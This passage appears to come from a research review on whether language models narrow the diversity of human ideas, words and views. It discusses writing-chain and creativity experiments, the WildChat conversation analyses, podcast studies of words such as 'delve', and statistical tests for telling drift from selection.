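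In the all-human and all-AI chains, people more often removed or transformed parts of the plot, while the model mostly paraphrased and elaborated. This difference may explain why revision by people is so effective. The researchers had told people to be creative and barred them from using AI or pasting text. Light editing, such as correcting a few words, is closer to what the model did.

Because the chains ran separately, there was no selection between stories, and one popular story could not take over. Learner bias could still operate, as could any effect of an earlier contributor's work on a later one. The model ran at a temperature of 0.5 with the same random seed throughout, and repeated seeds can make outputs more alike, as in the software problem described earlier. In a check with a temperature of 1 and a new seed for each call, the all-AI chains became more diverse but remained less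 diverse than the all-human chains at every stage, so the ranking of the two is more reliable than the size of the gap.

### A rare strategy that people kept

People can also preserve something rare that a machine introduces. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), players had ten moves to collect points on a network of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people tend to avoid such losses. In 15 human-only populations, only one of 600 participants discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person.

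In 15 other populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had found the strategy through training. All later players were people. Each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and then demonstrated a solution for the next generation. In nine of these populations, people still used the strategy in the final generation, four generations after the machines. In the other six, it survived for a while and then disappeared.

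Drift probably didn't cause most of the losses, although it can occur in populations this small. Suppose only one player in a generation of eight uses the strategy. If each of the eight learners sees a separate random selection of five players, the chance that none of them sees that player is about 1 in 2,600. More likely, people saw the strategy but failed to learn it or pass it on, which is a form of learner bias.

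The visible scores gave the strategy an advantage. In the first generation of learners, 90 percent chose a machine to learn from, without knowing which players were machines. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated learners who picked their teachers at random instead of by score, the machines had no lasting effect.

This result is encouraging for an obscure fact or technique that demonstrably works, but less so for a rare moral view, which has no score to attract learners. If people went by popularity instead, they would favour the majority view. The strategy was also rare only among people, since three of the eight players in the first generation already used it. The experiment had no text sampling, and no machine influence after the first generation, so it can't show whether people would keep the strategy while a model continued to promote the common one.

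### After ChatGPT is gone

One way to tell whether people have copied a model's answers or changed their minds is to take the model away. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, did this with 61 students. All of them worked without ChatGPT on the first day. For the next five days, about half used it for creative tasks. Everyone then worked without it on day 7 and again on day 30.

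One daily task was to list unusual uses for an everyday object. The table shows how similar in meaning the ideas within each group were.

| Day | Group that never used ChatGPT | ChatGPT group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before use | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| 2 to 6, during use (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 7, without ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 30, without ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

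Most of the gap disappeared as soon as the students lost access to ChatGPT, as we would expect if they had been copying from it. A smaller gap remained, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety persists. That would mean the students had learned something from ChatGPT that continued to shape their ideas.

The evidence for persistence is mixed. A second measure, based on how widely the ideas spread across a map of meanings, showed no gap on day 7 but a clear one on day 30. On the other daily task, improving a product, similarity on day 7 was 0.62 in the ChatGPT group and 0.60 in the other group. It is not obvious why the effect would grow during three weeks without the experiment's tool, and the day 30 result comes from a single task about uses for a sponge. The comparison also used many pairs of ideas from the same few dozen people. If the statistical test treated those pairs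 as independent, it overstated how certain the difference is.

The students' creativity ratings rose with ChatGPT and mostly returned to the level of the other group afterwards. However, later experiments by Kumar et al. (2024) found that help from a language model can improve creative work in the short term but may hinder people who then work without it. This result concerns how well people perform, and people can perform worse without their ideas becoming more alike.

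No participant in Liu and colleagues' experiment passed work to another, so it isolates the effect of a person's own experience with the model from drift along a chain and selection by an audience. Like the experiments with faces and dots, it didn't involve firm convictions.

### Gains in mixed groups, losses among separate users

The mixed story network gained diversity over time, but when people use a model separately, their work usually becomes less diverse as a group. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found that writers who received story ideas from a model wrote stories that were more alike. The essay and brainstorming experiments described earlier also suggest that separate use reduces diversity.

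Much of the conflict comes from different comparisons. Studies of separate users compare them with people who work without a model, whereas most of the gains in mixed groups are over models alone. In the six-stage writing chains, every combination of people and the model ended up less diverse than the all-human chains, and all except those with human reviewers ended up more diverse than the all-AI chains. The diversity of mixed games in the word search also fell between that of people and Gemini. A developer would gain variety by replacing pure model output with such mixed text, but would lose variety by replacing human writing with it.

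Only the mixed story network ended with more diversity than both people alone and the model alone, and diversity there was measured by counting words. GPT-4o also began that experiment with more diversity than people, which is unusual. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets of human ideas and ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4, and the models' ideas were less diverse in all five. The shared starting story may explain why GPT-4o was an exception. People who kept John, the cat and the keys made their stories more alike by this measure, while the model discarded those details.

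The remaining difference probably depends on the model's input. Separate users tend to give the model similar requests, so they draw on the same few ideas. In a mixed chain, the model starts from text that other people have already taken in different directions. This explanation fits both Gemini's more varied guesses alongside people and the success of the human planners.

If a shared source causes the loss, more varied sources should reduce it. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) tested this by repeating Doshi and Hauser's experiment with story ideas from a range of AI personas. In the original, one AI idea raised the similarity of the stories by 0.87 points and a choice of five raised it by 0.72, from a base of about 90. In the repeat, similarity fell by 0.49 points with one idea and 0.36 with a choice of five, but neither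 fall was statistically significant. The repeat had only 97 observations, but its margins of error exclude increases as large as the original estimates.

A model can also leave the ideas to the user. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who worked with a model that asked them questions ended with more diverse ideas than they started with. When the model made suggestions instead, the effect on diversity seemed to depend on the task.

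A persona can express the 2 percent view only if someone knows to create a persona that holds it, or if the model produces one by chance. In the six-stage writing experiment, giving the model varied personas made the all-AI chains more diverse, but they were still less diverse than the all-human chains. If the model instead asks users what they think before it answers, someone who holds the rarest view can supply it, even if the developer doesn't know of it and the model wouldn't have generated it.

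## Telling the mechanisms apart in real-world data

In an experiment, a researcher can switch off a mechanism, for example by sampling without a cut-off or by hiding which answers come from a machine. On the web, all the mechanisms can operate at once, and she may know only that a view has become rarer since last year. To find the cause, she has to look at how the view became rarer.

### What each mechanism should leave behind

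The table lists the trace each mechanism should leave if it acts alone. These traces are inferences from the theory and experiments in earlier sections, not an established test. A replicate is one of several separate loops that start from the same data.

| Mechanism | Expected trace (inferred) | Data needed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Different replicates lose different views, while the average across replicates stays the same | Many replicates |
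| Learner bias | Every replicate moves the same way, and larger samples don't prevent it | Replicates with samples of different sizes |
| Truncated sampling | Options below a certain probability disappear at once, while the rest keep their relative shares | The model's probabilities and its output |
| Preference optimisation | Views lose share in order of their reward, whether they are common or rare | Reward scores, and output from before and after the training |
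| Deference | The change grows with people's exposure to the model and appears in what they write unaided | A record of each person's exposure, and their later unaided writing |

Suppose ten separate loops start from the four-view question. If four loops lose only the 2 percent view, two lose only the 8 percent view and the other four keep every view, drift is a likely cause. If all ten lose the 2 percent view, the cause is probably systematic, unless the samples were so small that drift alone would have removed it from nearly every loop.

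Comparing replicate loops can separate drift from the other mechanisms, which are systematic and so move every loop in the same direction. For the same reason, it cannot separate those mechanisms from one another. The order in which views are lost helps a little in telling them apart. If the 60 percent view shrinks while the 2 percent view grows, neither truncation nor a low temperature can be the cause, since both favour views that are already common.

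Output alone can't always show which mechanism reduced diversity. Raters who reward familiar answers can leave each view with exactly the same share of the output as sampling at temperature 0.5 does. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to sample the same model at temperature 1. The rare view's share would recover if the sampler had suppressed it, but not if training had.

### Chance or a consistent force in the history of English

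Historical linguists face a similar problem, since they have only one history of English and can't rerun it. In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017) borrowed the frequency increment test from population genetics, which checks whether a form's share changes more consistently than it would by chance. They count as selection anything that makes speakers more likely to copy one form than another, whatever its source.

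Under drift, the expected change from one period to the next is zero. Its typical size depends on the current share and on how much time has passed. The test therefore divides each change by a measure of that size:

Y_i = (v_i − v_(i−1)) / √(2 × v_(i−1) × (1 − v_(i−1)) × (t_i − t_(i−1))),

where v_i is the form's share at time t_i. A standard t-test then checks whether the average of these values differs from zero.

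Suppose a view's share falls from 50 to 35 percent over five equal periods. If the readings are 50, 46, 44, 40, 38 and 35, the test gives a p-value of about 0.002, so drift alone is an unlikely explanation. If they are 50, 44, 49, 41, 43 and 35, the p-value is about 0.33, and drift could easily account for the whole fall. A researcher with only the first and last readings couldn't tell these cases apart.

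Newberry and colleagues applied the test to 36 verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", in American texts from 1810 to 2009. They found selection for six. Four were moving towards the irregular form ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove") and two towards the regular one ("weaved" and "smelled"). The estimated false-discovery rate was 30 percent, so about two of the six may be false alarms. For most of the other verbs, drift was enough to explain the change.

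Drift was stronger for rarer verbs, as the theory predicts. The researchers also showed that purely random changes, averaged over long periods, can look like a smooth S-shaped curve. Linguists have often taken such curves as evidence that speakers preferred the winning form. Similarly, a graph of a rare view's steady decline across a few model versions could look like evidence of a bias against that view even if the changes were random.

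One mechanism can also lead to another. The use of "do" in questions, as in "Do they say?", may have spread by chance. Newberry and colleagues suggest that its popularity there then created pressure to use it in negative statements, where they found selection. A view could similarly become common in a model's output by chance, and then become more common because raters find it familiar.

A high p-value doesn't show that drift was the cause. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018) points out that the test often misses selection that is very weak or very strong, and that it works better with more points in time. *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) applies a newer method to English verbs and reports that it is more reliable. Newberry and colleagues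 had found that drift was enough to explain the shifts from "burnt" to "burned" and from "spilt" to "spilled", but the preprint of the newer study reports selection for both verbs, with p-values of 0.004 and practically zero.

These limits matter even more for generative models. A chatbot may go through only a handful of versions in the period a researcher studies, compared with two centuries of texts for the verbs. A sampling cut-off is also an extreme case of strong selection, because it can reduce a view from 2 percent to zero in one step, leaving no gradual trend to test. Even a clear result would only rule out drift as the sole cause. It would not distinguish between learner bias, raters' preferences and deference, since all three would count as selection.

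### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues, who showed how trust between people and a chatbot can lock in a false belief, also looked for signs of a feedback loop in real conversations. They used WildChat, which contains logs from a website that gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their conversations. The data cover 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over twelve months. For their main analysis, the researchers removed 97,809 conversations that mostly looked like automated use.

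Researchers tested whether the ideas in people's own messages became less varied over time, and whether the trend in variety turned downward when the site switched to a new version of a model. The new version would have learned from more recent human data, including data that earlier versions had influenced.

To measure variety, they used language models to extract concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change", and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree. Specific concepts are at the ends of the branches, and clusters become broader towards the root. The measure, called lineage diversity, takes random pairs of concepts and finds the smallest cluster that contains both:

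D = 1 − log(average of N/n) / log N,

where N is the size of the whole tree and n is the size of that cluster. If every pair has only the whole tree in common, D is 1. If the tree has a million concepts and every pair meets in a cluster of 1,000, D is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, D is 0.

Qiu and colleagues focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden. The diversity of these concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. When they counted every concept and kept the automated messages, diversity fell with both models, but removing those messages made the GPT-3.5 trend positive.

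The results for version changes were more consistent. The researchers fitted one curve to the data before each switch and another to the data after it, then tested for a kink, meaning a sudden change of slope. Most outside influences on what people write change gradually, so a kink on the date of a switch suggests that the switch contributed to it. Value-laden diversity turned downward at all three switches with enough data. Other measures mostly showed the same pattern, although the evidence for the last GPT-3.5 switch was mixed.

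A change in who was using the site could also produce a kink in the overall trend, so Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for factors such as language, date and length of conversation. All six of their estimates, which used different measures and subsets of the data, linked version changes to lower diversity for the individual user, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure fell just short (p = 0.07), and another estimate had a p-value of 0.98. The estimates draw on many of the same conversations, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

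The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They acknowledge that GPT may not have trained on these logs. Their argument instead assumes that WildChat resembles general GPT use.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that assumption. It compares a larger version of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and finds that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and automated requests. Over time, text generation also grew from 23 to 55 percent of WildChat conversations, while simple factual lookups fell from 32 to 17 percent. Such a shift in tasks could alter the variety of concepts even if no one's views changed.

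In the Copilot data, changes across the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individual users, and came mainly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. This is a good reason to give more weight to the per-user estimates, even though they are less conclusive than the overall trends. Such estimates are harder to make from WildChat, which identifies users only by a scrambled internet address that several people may share.

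### What could have caused the kinks

Several mechanisms could explain a downward kink. A new version may differ from the old one in learner bias, decoding settings and preference training. If its answers are narrower, people's follow-up messages may become narrower too. That could happen even if the new version had learned nothing from its predecessor's users, so a kink doesn't show that the loop has closed. Drift is less likely to explain three kinks in the same direction, given the number of conversations.

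Deference would also fit, but diversity should then fall as people use the model more. Qiu and colleagues found that diversity fell with use among heavy users but rose with use among light users. They think people who found GPT less useful probably stopped using it, which would distort the comparison.

Habit could also explain why a user's messages become more repetitive. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how 7,955 WildChat users worded their opening requests. Active users settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five conversations, but different users didn't become more alike. A user may therefore repeat herself because she has found a formula that works, rather than because she has adopted the model's style. When people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started to experiment again. If the same happens after smaller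 updates, a brief burst of variety followed by a return to habit could look like a downward kink.

Even a real fall in lineage diversity would be weak evidence about rare views. Suppose the tree has a million concepts, and people's messages mention only the four views, each as an unrelated concept. Losing the 2 percent view would lower the measure only from 0.057 to 0.054. Many messages also name a topic without taking a position. Four people with four different views might all ask whether assisted dying is wrong, and the measure would count their messages as identical.

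### Words that people say aloud

Deference should also change what people produce without the model's help. Written text is poor evidence of this because the writer may have pasted it from ChatGPT. Speech is better evidence, but only if it is unscripted. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in talks at machine-learning conferences, but some speakers may have had a model write their talks.

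Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared about 11 million words from conversational podcasts about science and technology from before 2022 with about 11 million from after it. Twenty words that models overuse became about 23 percent more common on average, while the frequency of their synonyms did not change significantly. "Surpass" and "boast" became more than twice as common, but "realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer.

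They leave open whether models caused the rise, partly because many of these words were already becoming more popular. One podcast, *Lex Fridman*, supplied about 21 percent of the words in their first period and 31 percent in the second, so part of the rise could reflect its host and guests.

In a much larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, now extended to April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues tried to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. They analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison from words it neither favours nor avoids, weighted so that their combined trend before ChatGPT's release matched the favoured word's.

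Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts rose to about 44 percent above its comparison. Anderson and colleagues had found a similar rise of 47 percent, but their sample contained only about 30 uses before and 50 after, too few to rule out chance. In the larger study, 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of the release date.

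The rise in "delve" also fits the expected link with exposure to ChatGPT. It was largest in science and technology, smaller in education and business, and absent in sports. But field is only a rough guide to exposure, because nobody recorded how much each speaker had used ChatGPT.

An experiment by the same team provides that missing link on a small scale. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for each item, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 had noticed anything about its choice of words.

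Each person saw a randomly chosen synonym, so differences between people can't explain the result. It shows that people carry a model's words into their own speech, at least for a few minutes, but not that they gave up their own judgement, since "mug" and "cup" were both acceptable.

The podcast findings are also evidence of spread rather than loss, because words that ChatGPT favours became more common but words it avoids didn't become correspondingly rarer. "Delve" was a rare word in speech, so its rise briefly made part of the tail more common.

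After its rise, "delve" had fallen 15 percent below its comparison in science and technology podcasts by the latest months of data. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once they associated it with AI, and later GPT versions also used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. People can therefore reverse a model's influence, but they probably have to notice it first, and an overused word is much easier to notice than a moral view that never comes up.

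### Why nobody can yet follow the whole circle

To follow a view from one model to the next, a researcher would need four linked records: what each person saw from the model, what that person later wrote or said without it, which of those words entered the next training set, and how the next model answered. No public dataset contains all four. The podcasts contain unaided speech but no record of what the speakers had seen from a model. WildChat records what people saw and how they replied, but not what they wrote elsewhere or whether any of it reached GPT's training data.

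*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) covers another step of the loop by turning WildChat conversations into preference data for training. In about 27 percent of the user messages it analysed, users tried again with a correction or clarification, which a developer can use to learn what was wrong with the first answer. But to complete the loop, the same people would have to use the resulting model, and someone would have to collect what they wrote afterwards.

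Chatbot companies have most of the missing records but have reasons not to publish them. Microsoft's Copilot logs are private, for example, so Hicke and Tomlinson could release their classifications only for WildChat. Outside researchers also can't reliably tell which web pages people wrote without AI help. And because many people now use models from several companies, even a perfect record of one chatbot wouldn't show what its users had picked up from the others.

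Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run a proper test, because they can randomly vary what users see and follow those users for longer. Outsiders could do part of this with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers.

For the four-view question, such an experiment could show one group all four views in their true proportions and another group only the three most common. Both groups would later answer the question without the chatbot, and the researchers would train a separate model on each group's answers. If fewer people in the second group expressed the rarest view, and the model trained on their answers gave it less often, the experiment would have traced a loss from the chatbot's answers to people's answers and then to a new model. The researchers would need to repeat it with many separate groups, because a single pair could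 easily differ by chance on a view that only 2 percent of people hold.
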